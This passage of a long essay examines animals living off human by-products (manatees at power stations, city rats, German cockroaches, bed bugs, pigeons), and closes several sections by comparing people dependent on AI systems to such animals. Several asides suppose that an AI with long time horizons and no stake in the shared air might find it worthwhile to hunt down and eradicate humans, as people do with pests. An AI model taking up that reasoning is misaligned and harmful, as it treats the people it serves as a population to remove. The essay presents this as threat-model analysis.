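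Regions differ widely from the state average. On the Atlantic coast, where no natural springs support manatees, 66.6% of the animals counted over the whole period were at power stations, rising to 82.9% in the 2010 freeze. Along the upper St. Johns River almost all used a single spring, and in the north-west 88.6% used springs. These two populations are the smallest, but they have grown steadily for decades. So the Atlantic population is probably anthrodependent, while the St. Johns River population clearly doesn't need power stations.

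### When the heat goes off

The few cases on record suggest that many manatees do not swim south when a warm outflow stops. In November 1997 a factory at Amelia Island, in the far north-east of Florida, moved its outflow to deeper water to meet water-quality standards, which made it useless to manatees. State and federal agencies agreed to the change because it affected only a few animals and would let the agencies see what the manatees did. According to the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Summary of Warm Water Refugia Issues*, most stayed in north-east Florida and south-east Georgia, and some died, apparently of cold.

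*Manatees and power plants* (Yehle, 2016) describes a 20-day shutdown of a power station at Fort Myers in 1985. The manatees stayed there until it started up again, and luckily the three cold fronts that came through in that time were mild.

The main reason seems to be that calves learn to use a refuge by following their mothers there in their first winters, and usually keep using it for life. Generations of manatees have therefore learned to go to places that will eventually close. People have also dammed some springs, built over others, and pumped away the groundwater that feeds them, so the manatees can't simply return to the habitat their ancestors used.

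Manatees can die of cold or hunger even when power stations supply warm water. At least 252 died of cold in early 2010, roughly ten times the usual yearly number, although the stations were running. In severe cold the stations can't always heat the water enough. A warm outflow may also be far from the seagrass that manatees eat. By late 2020, years of algal blooms fed by pollution had killed about 90% of the seagrass in the Indian River Lagoon, on the Atlantic coast. About 2,000 manatees died in Florida over two years, many of them from starvation. The state eventually fed manatees lettuce beside the Cape Canaveral power station, where officials heated extra water to attract them. Deliberately giving wild animals food and warmth is closer to keeping them than to leaving by-products for them to find.

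### A supply that regulators protect

Power stations need a permit to release warm water. If state and federal wildlife officials decide that a station provides critical habitat for manatees, its owner must draw up a protection plan and follow it. The plan covers the temperature and steadiness of the outflow and what the owner will do if the flow is interrupted in winter. When the Fort Myers station had to shut down temporarily again, 17 years after the first time, its owner installed a water heater. Heating the water at one offline station in 2011 cost $5 million.

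The federal government listed manatees as endangered in 1967 and changed their status to threatened in 2017. Yehle reports that Florida's population grew from fewer than 1,000 at the first listing to more than 6,300 by 2016, and Palomba puts it in the high 8,000s in 2020 and 2021. Both warm outflows and speed limits for boats helped the recovery. Public affection matters too. Families have visited the manatees at power stations for generations, and one company built a $5 million manatee visitor centre.

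The protection governs how a station runs, but stations can still close, and some of the pressure to close comes from environmental policy. In the 2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency nearly banned the type of cooling that most of Florida's stations use, which kills fish. Companies considered closing stations to avoid expensive refits. The agency then exempted older stations, and the manatees kept their refuges. Now the move away from fossil fuels threatens the same outflows. WLRN reports that the state wildlife commission expects warm-water releases to end at all the major sites within about 30 years.

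Fridrich, a biologist at the Save the Manatee Club, says that thousands of manatees would die if the stations went offline without a plan. According to models cited by a conservationist whom Palomba interviewed, there is a nearly 50% chance that manatee numbers in the Atlantic and south-western regions will fall by at least 30% over the coming century as stations close. The federal official in charge of manatee recovery told Yehle in 2016 that manatees would not disappear if the stations were lost. These claims are compatible, because the spring-fed populations would probably survive even if many manatees died on the Atlantic coast.

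There is time to prepare, and some preparation has worked. In 2015 the Army Corps of Engineers dug three deep basins beside a canal in south-west Florida, where groundwater keeps the water warm without a power station. Manatees have used the site consistently since. But the federal government's first warm-water task force, set up in 2000, had disbanded by 2007. The action plan it drafted in 2004 was updated in 2019 but still had no dedicated funding as of 2024. The Marine Mammal Commission points out that manatees took about 50 years to become this dependent on power stations, and that moving them to other refuges could take as long.

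AI systems might give off waste heat that people could use, for instance from data centres, but the manatees' experience suggests that keeping the supply would be harder than getting it. Manatee refuges have lasted because people with power over the stations value manatees for their own sake and have accepted some cost to keep them alive. Those people have not yet paid for what the manatees will need after the stations close. People who relied on an AI system's heat would need the system to keep caring about them after it had found a better way to cool its machines.

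## The brown rat: widely hunted, seldom eradicated

People have been trying to get rid of the brown rat (*Rattus norvegicus*, or Norway rat) for centuries, whereas they harmed sparrows, vultures and manatees unintentionally. Yet most cities still have plenty of rats. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the world spends about US$500 million a year on fighting rats, and that rats do about $27 billion of damage a year in the United States alone. Control achieves so little mainly because rats breed fast and new ones easily move in.

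City rats live mostly on human food waste. They burrow in bare soil, such as the pit around a street tree, or nest in clutter such as old furniture and shipping pallets, ideally close to a restaurant's bins. Their food is unevenly distributed. *The Characteristics of Wild Rat (Rattus spp.) Populations from an Inner-City Neighborhood* reports that rat density also varies from one city block to the next, possibly because some blocks offer more resources. Predators do little to limit rat numbers. Richardson and colleagues mention a study of feral cats in a city that found a predation rate on rats below 1%.

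In cold countries, brown rats can't survive without people. According to the Government of Alberta's *History of rat control in Alberta*, they can't live in natural areas in Canada or survive the winter in a cultivated field. Canadian rats are therefore anthrodependent, and removing their food and shelter should control them, but cities have mostly relied on poison and traps.

### Rat trends in 16 cities

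Few cities count their rats, though news reports often say that rats are increasing everywhere. Richardson and colleagues instead used monthly records of public complaints and inspections from 16 cities, 13 of them American. The records covered 7 to 17 years, averaging about 12.

A Mann-Kendall test measured the trend in each city. The test compares every pair of months in a city's record and produces a score, *z*, which is positive if the later month had more reports more often than it had fewer. Reports rose significantly in eleven cities, led by Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas or St. Louis.

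The score depends on how consistently reports rise, not how much, so a small, steady increase over 17 years can score higher than a large, erratic one over seven. Washington's rats therefore didn't necessarily multiply three times as fast as Boston's, even though the city's score was three times as high.

The researchers then looked for features of a city that were associated with a stronger trend. Five variables together explained 66% of the variation between cities. Warming above the city's long-term average had a weight of 40.7%, lack of vegetation (a stand-in for urbanisation) 34.3%, and human population density 19.4%. Economic output per person and average minimum temperature had weights of only 3.4% and 2.3%. The paper describes these weights as shares of all the variation, but they add up to about 100%, so they are presumably shares of the 66%. Warming would then account for about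 27% of the total variation.

That is still a lot for one variable, but 16 cities are too few to separate the effects of five variables cleanly, and some of the variables are correlated: denser cities have also warmed more, for instance. The proposed mechanism is that milder winters let rats forage and breed for more of the year. If so, reports should have risen most in the winter months, or in the cities with the coldest winters. Richardson and colleagues looked for both patterns and found neither. Warming may well help rats, but this study is weak evidence for how it does so, and it includes no tropical cities.

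Studies in Chicago, Barcelona and three Dutch cities found that rat complaints matched trapping results fairly well. Some people are readier to complain than others, but Richardson and colleagues argue that this matters little when they compare a whole city with itself over time. They also left out cities that had changed their reporting methods. Comparing a city with itself deals with differences between neighbourhoods, but not with the whole city becoming readier to report, which may have happened in Boston. CBS News' *Boston rat complaints are way up in 2026* (2026) gives 6,581 complaints so far in the year, nearly 900 more than the year before. Meanwhile, a local festival was running "rat walks" on which residents download the city's app and report rats, and a city official was asking more people to call.

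The results for poison are discouraging. New York used much more of it between 2014 and 2019, but rat sightings rose throughout. An intensive campaign in Salvador, Brazil, barely reduced the number of rats. Richardson and colleagues therefore want cities to focus on becoming less suitable for rats, mainly by securing food waste. They doubt that most cities will ever eliminate rats completely.

### New York puts its rubbish in bins

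For decades, New Yorkers left their rubbish on the pavement in plastic bags, which rats can easily open. In 2022 the city began requiring bins instead, starting with restaurants, food shops and similar businesses. Since November 2024, residential buildings with up to nine flats have had to use them too. The rules now cover about 70% of the city's waste, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Kampagne gegen Schädlinge* (2026). People must also put rubbish out later in the evening, and the city collects some of it from midnight, so the food spends less time on the street.

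New Yorkers reported 10,945 rat sightings between the start of 2026 and late August, 20% fewer than the 13,740 in the same period of 2025. Monthly reports had by then been lower than a year earlier for nineteen months in a row. Other counts for 2026 show somewhat larger falls. RTVI's *Мутанты и интеллектуалы* (2026), for example, gives 29% up to 18 June, apparently because it counts complaints about all rodents.

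In *Trash containers leading to drop in rat complaints, NYC's sanitation commissioner says*, the city's sanitation commissioner told CBS News that the bins caused the drop. He may be right, but his department runs the programme, and reports of rats were already falling before the residential rule took effect. The New York City Department of Sanitation's *The Trash Revolution, Year One* (2024), published seven months before that rule began, shows a 6.4% fall over the programme's first year. The earlier rules for businesses could explain that fall, but so could something unrelated to bins.

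Parts of Harlem provide a slightly better test, because the city installed large, sealed street bins there in the summer of 2025. Sightings there then fell by 25%, according to CBS News' *NYC to install thousands more specialized garbage bins across 5 boroughs*. This is only slightly more than the citywide fall. RTVI adds that the city began testing contraceptive bait in Harlem that same summer, so the bins may not explain the whole decline. In the East Village, which does not yet have the new bins throughout, complaints rose 37.6% between January and July, from 218 to 300. Infobae's *Nueva York vuelve a liderar el ranking de ciudades más infestadas* (2026) reports that the sanitation department blames three trouble spots, which suggests that a few bad addresses can shift the figures for a whole neighbourhood.

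The bins are probably working, though less well than the "70% of waste" figure might suggest. Some buildings won't comply with the rules, and rats can still eat litter and whatever is in the remaining bags. The city plans to have all its rubbish in containers by 2031. If reports of rats stop falling long before then, the bins will be a less likely explanation for the earlier decline.

### The arithmetic of control

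A standard equation from population ecology explains why bins could do what decades of poison did not. Let *N* be the number of rats, *K* the carrying capacity, *r* the yearly growth rate of a small population with nothing to limit it, and *h* the yearly rate at which people kill rats. Then the change in numbers over time is

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *hN*

The first part is natural growth. It is close to *rN* when rats are few and have plenty to eat, and it shrinks to zero as *N* approaches *K* and food runs short. The second part is the killing. Numbers settle where the two are equal, which is at

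*N* = *K*(1 − *h*/*r*)

The population declines to zero only if *h* is at least as large as *r*. If *h* is smaller, a stable population remains, and the survivors breed faster than before because each has more food.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 3 a year, so that a small population would grow about twentyfold in a year. Mousa, in *How Alberta eradicated rats*, says that rats can have 50 to 80 surviving young a year, which would allow even faster growth. Suppose also that *h* is 1, a rate that would remove 63% of the population in a year if the rats weren't breeding. The population would level off at two-thirds of *K*. If the city then halved the food, *K* would halve, and so would the number of rats, to one-third of the original *K*.

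The table applies this to a neighbourhood that can support 900 rats.

| Situation | *K* | *h* | Rats arriving per year | Rats remaining | Rats killed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Ordinary control | 900 | 1 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Twice the killing rate | 900 | 2 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| Ordinary control, half the food | 450 | 1 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
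| Ordinary control, with arrivals | 900 | 1 | 100 | 646 | 646 |
| Killing faster than growth | 900 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 in the end |
| Killing faster than growth, with arrivals | 900 | 4 | 100 | 79 | 316 |

Either doubling the killing rate or halving the food would leave 300 rats, but with half the food the city would have to kill only half as many each year to hold the population at that level. The food would also stay reduced for as long as the bins lasted. If the city stopped ordinary control, its rats would grow from two-thirds of *K* to 90% in about six months. Even a single campaign that killed 90% of the rats would give little relief, since the population would be back to half of *K* in about nine months.

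Under ordinary control, 100 rats a year arriving from nearby blocks make little difference, raising the total from 600 to 646. But the same 100 make eradication impossible. With *h* at 4, well above *r*, the neighbourhood would be clear of rats if it were sealed off. With arrivals, it keeps about 79 rats, and people must go on killing four times that many every year. Richardson and colleagues warn that this can happen in cities that concentrate rat control on their wealthier areas, because rats from neglected districts constantly restock the others.

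The killing rate that leaves two-thirds of the rats would wipe out a slow-breeding animal. Feral horses under culling increase by about 20% a year, which makes *r* roughly 0.18. With *h* at 1, a herd of 10,000 would shrink by more than half every year and be gone in about 11 years. Poisoning in effect removed South Asia's vultures at this sort of rate. People breed more slowly than horses, so the rat's survival under attack is no reason to expect that humans could survive even a half-hearted effort to remove them.

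### What eradication requires

In the equation, *h* stays the same however few rats are left. Real killing rates usually fall as animals become scarce, because each one takes longer to find. This is a large part of Bomford and O'Brien's (2020) argument in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a feasibility study that dates from the mid-1990s but was posted later. They count a campaign as eradication only if it has a fixed end date and gets rid of the animals for good, and they regard a campaign without an end date as control.

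They think three conditions are essential:

- People remove animals faster than the population can grow, at every density and not just when animals are plentiful.
- No animals arrive from outside, and nobody releases any.
- Every animal that can breed is at risk from at least one of the methods in use.

Three more conditions determine whether eradication is a better choice than control. People must be able to detect the animals when very few are left, the benefits must justify the cost, and the public and the law must allow the work. Someone also has to keep paying after the damage has stopped and the hunters are catching almost nothing. Bomford and O'Brien quote the ecologist Graeme Caughley's warning that most attempts to wipe out a population end as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting". The second row of the table fits this description, since people remove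 600 rats every year without eliminating the population.

Eradication requires that no new animals arrive from outside, which explains much of its record of success and failure. A campaign against muskrats in Scotland succeeded because the population was isolated and had fewer than 5,000 animals, while campaigns in continental Europe, where muskrats were widespread, failed. California has declared 27 successful insect eradications, but 15 were of the same fruit fly.

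The third condition fails if some animals avoid traps or can survive the poison. Many rat poisons, starting with warfarin, are anticoagulants. They block an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and the animal dies of internal bleeding over several days. Some rodents inherit a slightly different form of the enzyme that keeps working despite the poison. Poisoning then kills their competitors and leaves them the food, so their share of the population grows with each campaign, as happens with cockroaches and insecticides. RTVI describes a Rutgers University study of 300 rodents from cities in the eastern United States, in which about 70% of the mice had mutations that protect them against common poisons. Resistance develops more slowly in rats, apparently because they are wary of unfamiliar food and eat less of the bait. They are also wary of traps, and cameras recorded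 individual rats approaching a trap up to 300 times in a week without touching it.

Even when eradication is possible, cost often decides whether people attempt it. Eradication is expensive at the start and pays off over many years, and economists discount benefits more the later they come. In a hypothetical case from Bomford and O'Brien, eradication may pay for itself over 30 years without discounting, but not at a discount rate of 10% a year. Impatience is therefore part of the reason people tend to put up with pests. An AI system that planned over centuries might discount much less, and it could find eradication worthwhile where a city council would settle for control.

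### The last goats on Raoul Island

Hunters took 12 years to remove every feral goat from New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers 2,943 hectares. The island easily met the condition about immigration, since goats could get there only if someone brought them.

The hunters had more trouble removing goats faster than they bred. They culled once a year, and the survivors learned to avoid the hunters and their dogs. As goat numbers fell, the vegetation grew back, giving the remaining goats more food and cover. Their birth rate doubled, so the hunters had to remove twice as large a share each year just to keep numbers falling. The last five goats cost $10,000 each, and the very last one took 1,000 hunter-days. That works out to only $10 per hunter-day, so one of the figures is probably inexact. Stopping at five goats would have saved money, but the hunters would have had to start again some years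 later.

Rats can be easier to clear from an island than goats, even though they breed much faster. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, a single round of bait dropped from the air can be enough to clear rodents. If the bait kills every rat within a few weeks, they have no time to breed or learn to avoid it, so their rate of increase, *r*, hardly matters. Mousa lists South Georgia and several New Zealand islands among the places that people have cleared of rats, all of them small and without permanent residents.

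At the time of their study, Bomford and O'Brien knew of no well-established introduced pest that people had eradicated from any continent. Methods have improved since then, and *Quantitative decision support for eradication* describes successes on increasingly large islands and in some mainland areas. Eradication is harder in a city, which has plenty of food and shelter and daily deliveries of goods. Helicopters also can't scatter poison there because of the people and pets.

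### How Alberta stays free of rats

Alberta, in western Canada, calls itself rat-free even though it has almost five million people and no sea to keep rats out. The term means that it has no established breeding population, not that it has no rats at all (O'Donovan 2026, *How Alberta went "rat free"*).

Brown rats spread west across Saskatchewan from the 1920s at about 24 km a year, and in 1950 government staff found them on a farm just inside Alberta. Mountains protect Alberta to the west and forest to the north, and few people live across its southern border, so rats could realistically enter only from Saskatchewan. The government set up a control zone along the Saskatchewan border, 600 km long and 29 km wide. Inspectors checked all farms and other premises in the zone, put out bait, and pressed owners to clear away food and shelter. An existing law made killing rats compulsory once the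 government had declared them a pest.

In 1952 and 1953, a private firm working on Alberta's rat control program blew about 64 tonnes of arsenic powder under 8,000 buildings, which poisoned livestock and pets for years. Known infestations in the border area rose from one in 1950 to 573 in 1955, no doubt partly because inspectors were getting better at finding them. They stayed between 394 and 637 a year until 1959, then dropped sharply, and inspectors now confirm between one and five a year. The province's claim to have had no breeding populations for over 70 years is hard to reconcile with the 1950s figures, unless it means that no population became permanent.

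Alberta has met some of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions better than others. It kills rats faster than they multiply because inspectors find infestations while they are small, which they did not do consistently in the first ten years. Every rat is within reach because rats there have to spend the winter in buildings, which someone can inspect. The public has also accepted the cost. The border municipalities complained early on that they were paying to protect everyone else, so the province took on half of the inspectors' pay in 1954 and all of it by 1975. Albertans, who are not allowed to keep pet rats, are now proud of the programme and send in hundreds of reports a year, most of which turn out to be of other animals.

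Alberta does not meet the condition about immigration. In 2025 it confirmed 47 rats from more than 800 reported sightings, according to Western Standard's *YOU DIRTY RAT*, which takes the numbers from another magazine. Most of the rats that now reach the province come on vehicles, which can carry them past the control zone. Franklin (2026) reports in *Dead rat found in Bowden, Alta.; officials call in Rat Patrol* that a dead rat was found near Bowden, about an hour's drive north of Calgary, in September 2026. Alberta has tried to control rats before they reach the province, and some of its municipal staff have worked on rat control in Saskatchewan, according to the Government of Alberta's *Rat control methods*. But rats keep coming, so the work has no end date. By Bomford and O'Brien's definition, this is control rather than eradication, although it holds the resident population at about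 zero.

Mousa argues that this was possible only because the province acted before rats settled in, and that its neighbours did not and can now only manage a permanent infestation. This seems right, because Alberta had to deal with a few hundred infestations near one border, while New York has an estimated two to three million rats across the whole city.

People tolerate swallows but not brown rats, which survive in most cities because getting rid of the last ones would cost more than anyone will pay. This expense gives some protection to any synanthrope that is hard to find, and people might be harder to find than rats because they can hide and plan. But people who lived off an AI system's by-products would have to stay close to its buildings and waste, as Alberta's rats do with farms, so a system willing to keep inspecting those places would know where to look.

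## The German cockroach: adaptation against a host that keeps changing its weapons

City rats survive pest control mainly by breeding fast and moving in from next door. The German cockroach (*Blattella germanica*) does much the same inside apartment buildings, but its populations also change genetically in response to the poisons people use, sometimes within a few years. This has helped it stay in kitchens through about 70 years of insecticide use.

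It also depends on people about as much as an animal can. Of roughly 4,500 described species of cockroach, about 30 live closely with people, according to *Cockroaches as Vectors of Pathogens and Antimicrobial Resistance*, and this one needs warm indoor spaces. It can walk around a building, but according to *Hierarchical Genetic Analysis of German Cockroach (Blattella germanica) Populations* (Vargo, Crissman and colleagues, 2014), it travels further only when people carry it. The University of Western Australia says there are no known wild populations and calls the species "fully domesticated" for that reason. This stretches the word, since people never chose to keep the cockroach.

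### From South Asia to heated kitchens

The species got its name because the first records came from central Europe, where it has no close relatives. For *Solving the 250-year-old mystery of the origin and global spread* (2024), Tang, Vargo and colleagues collected 281 cockroaches from 57 sites in 17 countries to find out where the species came from. They sequenced one gene in 53 of the insects and compared it with the same gene in other species. It differed at only nine of 1,536 positions from that of the Asian cockroach (*Blattella asahinai*), which is native to the lands around the Bay of Bengal and also lives on farmland. Two other relatives differed at 84 and 92 positions.

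Tang and colleagues then used more than 158,000 genetic markers across the genome to reconstruct the spread. They estimate that the German cockroach descended from the Asian cockroach about 2,100 years ago, probably by adapting to human settlements in India or Myanmar. It spread west to the Middle East about 1,200 years ago, perhaps with the traders and armies of the Islamic caliphates, and east into South-East Asia about 390 years ago, perhaps on European trading ships. It reached Europe about 270 years ago and most of the rest of the world in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

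These dates come from simulations of how the populations separated. The European date is the most secure because it fits written records from the 1760s. The main evidence for a link to particular empires is timing.

Until the nineteenth century, long journeys killed many German cockroaches, and the survivors could not withstand the cold where they arrived. Tang and colleagues think steam engines, plumbing and indoor heating removed both obstacles. As with the house mouse in Greece, food alone was not enough, and the cockroach spread widely only after people changed how they travelled and built. An unheated building in a cold country would presumably still kill it.

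*On the species status of Blattella germanica and Blattella asahinai* treats the Asian cockroach as a subspecies of the German one. If that is right, the species can live outdoors, but its indoor form is still anthrodependent.

### When sugar began to taste bitter

German cockroaches have evolved resistance to 42 insecticides in 219 documented cases, according to *Insecticide Resistance and Management Strategies in Urban Ecosystems*. Some break the poison down with enzymes. In others, the poison binds less well to the protein it targets, or passes more slowly through the insect's outer layer.

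In *Resistance development characteristics of reared German cockroach*, researchers exposed laboratory cockroaches to the insecticide chlorpyrifos for 23 generations. Resistance rose about 21.6-fold, slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The species has three or four generations a year, according to *Molecular evidence of Rdl mutations linked to Fipronil resistance in urban populations*, so 23 generations would take about six to eight years.

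Cockroaches can also survive by not eating the poison. From the mid-1980s, pest controllers increasingly used baits that mixed an insecticide with sugars, usually glucose and fructose. Before then, a dislike of glucose would have put a cockroach at a disadvantage, because it would have passed up good food. Once the baits arrived, cockroaches that disliked glucose survived while others ate the bait and died, and their offspring inherited the dislike. Within several years, baits that had worked very well were failing.

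Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal (2013), in *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior*, found out how this works in the insect's nerves. They recorded electrical impulses from taste hairs on the mouthparts, each of which contains four nerve cells. In ordinary cockroaches, fructose and glucose stimulate one of these cells, which leads the insect to eat, and caffeine stimulates another, which leads it to stop. (The remaining two cells respond to both kinds of taste and don't seem to affect the choice.)

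In glucose-averse cockroaches, glucose stimulated the bitter cell as well as the sugar cell, and it also made the sugar cell fire less. When the researchers added glucose to fructose, ordinary cockroaches found the mixture more attractive than fructose alone, but averse ones found it less attractive, as if it contained caffeine. The two kinds did not differ in their responses to pure fructose or pure caffeine, so the change seems to be specific to glucose and a few similar compounds. The most likely cause is a mutation that lets a receptor on the bitter cell detect glucose, though the experiment could not confirm this.

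The researchers also tested 19 populations, most of them from buildings in North Carolina and Puerto Rico, and found glucose-averse cockroaches in seven. The sample is too local to show how common the trait is worldwide. In the two field populations they examined more closely, glucose stimulated the bitter cell, as it had in the laboratory strain.

### What the aversion costs

Glucose-averse cockroaches grow and reproduce more slowly than ordinary ones, and some also have trouble mating. A courting male offers the female a sugary secretion from glands on his back, and she has to keep eating it long enough for him to attach. The secretion contains very little free glucose, but it does contain maltose and maltotriose, which are chains of glucose units. Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*, found that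 the female's saliva breaks these chains down into glucose within seconds. The secretion therefore turns bitter to an averse female as she eats it, and she often climbs off before the male can attach.

To check this explanation, the researchers added fructose to the secretion of ordinary males. Averse females then fed for longer and mated more often.

Evolution has already offset some of this harm. Averse females mate about as successfully with averse males as ordinary females do. *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy* (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal, 2023) reports that averse males produce more maltotriose, which saliva breaks down less easily, and begin copulating sooner. Neither trait is genetically linked to the aversion, so both probably evolved separately from it.

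The aversion also keeps young cockroaches, or nymphs, from being poisoned by adult droppings. Nymphs normally eat these droppings, which contain glucose and, after an adult has eaten bait, some of the insecticide. Nymphs with the aversion avoid them, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests*.

Bait makers could switch to fructose, which glucose-averse cockroaches still like. Maltose would be a poor substitute, because their saliva would turn it into glucose. A fructose bait would favour any cockroach that disliked fructose, so it might work only for a while.

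### One poison, several in turn, or two at once

The two standard strategies for slowing resistance are to rotate insecticides, so that no single resistance gene stays useful for long, and to mix two, so that an insect has to resist both to survive. *Rapid evolutionary responses to insecticide resistance management interventions by the German cockroach* (Fardisi, Gondhalekar and colleagues, 2019) compared these strategies with repeated use of a single insecticide in 100 apartments in Indianapolis and in Danville, Illinois.

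Before starting, the researchers had tested the local cockroaches against 14 insecticides and picked the ones the insects resisted least. For six months in 2016, they treated one group of apartments with abamectin bait. A second group got abamectin bait, boric acid bait and a spray in rotation. The third got only the same spray, a mixture of thiamethoxam and lambda-cyhalothrin. After four months the spray had failed so badly that the researchers replaced it with another bait.

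Only one of the six combinations of place and treatment, abamectin alone in Indianapolis, brought cockroach numbers close to zero. The same bait made no clear difference in Danville. Existing resistance is a plausible explanation, since 16% of Danville cockroaches had survived the test dose of abamectin before the trial and none from Indianapolis had. But Danville also had far more cockroaches, which could have made them harder to control. Traps there caught an average of 9.8 each over the trial, compared with 0.4 in Indianapolis.

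The researchers then bred from the survivors and tested the offspring, which had never been exposed to insecticide. In Indianapolis, at least half survived the abamectin dose that had killed every cockroach tested earlier. The successful treatment had left a few cockroaches that the same bait would be much less likely to kill.

Survivors of the abamectin treatment also produced offspring with more resistance to both ingredients of the spray, which the researchers had never used in those apartments. Fardisi and colleagues call this cross-resistance, meaning that resistance to one poison also protects against another. It would undermine rotation, because treatment with one poison would make the population more resistant to the next. Residents may also have contributed to the resistance. Many people buy sprays containing chemicals related to lambda-cyhalothrin, and the researchers were not allowed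 to collect data on what residents did. They also were not allowed to leave infested apartments untreated for comparison, so some of the rise and fall in cockroach numbers could be seasonal.

Mixing failed because more than 80% of the cockroaches could survive lambda-cyhalothrin before the trial, which made the mixture close to a single poison. The spray also repelled them, and Fardisi and colleagues suspect that it drove some into neighbouring apartments, although trap counts there did not change significantly.

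Rotation slowed the growth of resistance, and resistance to boric acid barely rose. But boric acid bait kills slowly, and the rotated apartments still had many cockroaches at the end.

The housing in the trial was the kind where the species does well. Pest controllers rely on bait because it is cheap and easy to use. In the United States, 85% of inner-city homes test positive for cockroach allergens, and sensitivity to these allergens is one of the strongest risk factors for asthma among poor city residents. People put up with the insects mainly because they can't afford or organise a campaign thorough enough to remove them.

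### The bed bug's disappearance and return

The common bed bug (*Cimex lectularius*) came much closer than the German cockroach to disappearing from rich countries. Fawthrop and colleagues' definition would exclude it because it is a blood-feeding parasite, but it shelters in furniture and walls and is exposed to the same poisons as the cockroach.

Bed bugs have lived with people for a very long time. In *Were bed bugs the first urban pest insect?*, Miles, Verrelli and colleagues (2025) compared the genomes of two lineages, one living with bats and one with humans, which separated about 245,000 years ago according to Virginia Tech (2025). The team used genetic variation to estimate how many insects were breeding at different times. Both lineages shrank towards the end of the last ice age, but the human one began to grow again about 13,000 years ago, while the bat one is still declining. Science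 News' *Bedbugs may have been one of the first urban pests* reports a second rise about 7,000 years ago.

Miles and colleagues connect this growth with the first cities. The first rise seems too early for cities and better fits the settled villages of the house mouse's early history. The dates also depend on how many generations the bugs had each year, and the team tried values from three to six. Still, the contrast between the lineages makes it likely that the bed bug benefited when people settled down.

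Before the 1940s, sprays usually had to hit a bed bug directly to kill it. DDT stayed poisonous on surfaces, so one thorough spraying could clear an infestation and keep it from returning for months, as *Moving From the Old to the New* explains. Armies began using it against bed bugs in barracks in 1942. By the 1950s, bed bugs had nearly vanished from American homes.

The first reported failure came five years later, in 1947, at a naval barracks in Pearl Harbor (*Insecticide resistance and resistance mechanisms in bed bugs, Cimex spp* gives both dates). But bed bugs did not return in large numbers for about another four decades. Pest controllers switched to malathion, which reduced them further, although *Deep Sequencing of Pyrethroid-Resistant Bed Bugs Reveals Multiple Mechanisms of Resistance* reports that they had evolved resistance to this too by the 1960s. Resistance alone therefore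 can't explain when they returned.

Complaints began to climb in the 1990s. Industry surveys later estimated a hundredfold increase in calls to pest controllers, and by 2010 reports had come from all 50 American states. *New Introductions, Spread of Existing Matrilines, and High Rates of Pyrethroid Resistance* lists resistance, more international travel, second-hand furniture and changes in how people control other pests as possible causes. Regulators had also withdrawn many older indoor insecticides, which left pest controllers relying heavily on one class, the pyrethroids. These causes probably worked together, with travel and furniture bringing the bugs in and resistance making them hard to remove.

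*Insecticide Resistance of Cimex lectularius L. Populations* (Yu, Ranabhat and Wang, 2023) reports tests on 13 bed bug populations from the United States. Seven had very high resistance to deltamethrin, a pyrethroid, but only one was highly resistant to neonicotinoids, a newer class. So some insecticides still work on many bed bugs, for now.

Many accounts say that DDT "essentially eradicated" bed bugs from American homes. By the stricter meaning used for rats, it only controlled them.

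### Why the defence works, and what could defeat it

Both insects have large populations, short generations and enough genetic variation that a few individuals may already be able to survive a new poison. People also help them adapt by attacking in stages and stopping before all the insects are dead.

A simple calculation suggests how much the steps matter. Suppose that a building holds 10,000 cockroaches and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a gene that protects it from poison A. The chance that at least one survives is

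1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Suppose that a different gene, equally rare, protects against poison B. If people use both poisons at once, only one cockroach in 100 million would survive on average, so the chance of any survivor in the building is about 0.01%. If they use A, wait until the building fills up again, and then use B, the population has about a 40% chance of surviving both. This assumes that one survivor can restart the population and that newcomers or new mutations bring back the rare genes. But if a single gene protects against both poisons, using them together is no better than using one, and the chance of a survivor is 63% again.

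A more capable and persistent controller could avoid the mistakes people make. It could test for resistance first, choose methods that don't share a weakness, treat the whole building at once and keep checking until no cockroaches were left. It could also remove their food beforehand to reduce their numbers. With 1,000 cockroaches in the building instead of 10,000, the chance that at least one survives poison A falls from 63% to about 10%.

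A controller couldn't change how fast cockroaches breed or stop mutations from arising. But genetic variation helps cockroaches only if some of it protects against the method in use. The controller could choose methods for which protective genes are rare or absent, such as heat, which is already one of the more effective treatments for bed bugs.

People also limit their use of insecticides because they live in the same rooms as the cockroaches, and many insecticides harm people too. An AI system would not breathe the air, so it would lack this reason for restraint unless it cared about someone who did.

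Humans could not rely on this kind of adaptation. Cockroaches go through 75 to 100 generations in one human generation of about 25 years. Selection also works by killing those without the right genes, which in the example above means 9,999 cockroaches out of 10,000. People can learn to avoid a danger within days and teach each other how, so fewer die. But a capable AI system could learn from their response just as quickly, whereas pest controllers took years to work out why cockroaches had stopped eating the bait.

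## Pigeons and crows: numbers set by food and public tolerance

Feral pigeon populations survive killing much as rat populations do, by replacing their losses quickly. Pigeons also have supporters, which rats and cockroaches mostly lack. In many cities some people feed pigeons on purpose, while their neighbours want the birds gone.

City pigeons descend from domestic birds, and people still supply most of their food. The biologist Daniel Haag-Wackernagel puts their world population at 170–340 million in *Tauben in der Stadt*, a 2016 booklet for the animal protection society Tierschutz beider Basel. He links their increase after the Second World War to cheaper food and the weakening of a religious rule against throwing bread away. He thinks many cities would have no pigeons without food from people, which would make those populations anthrodependent.

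### Twenty years of killing in Basel

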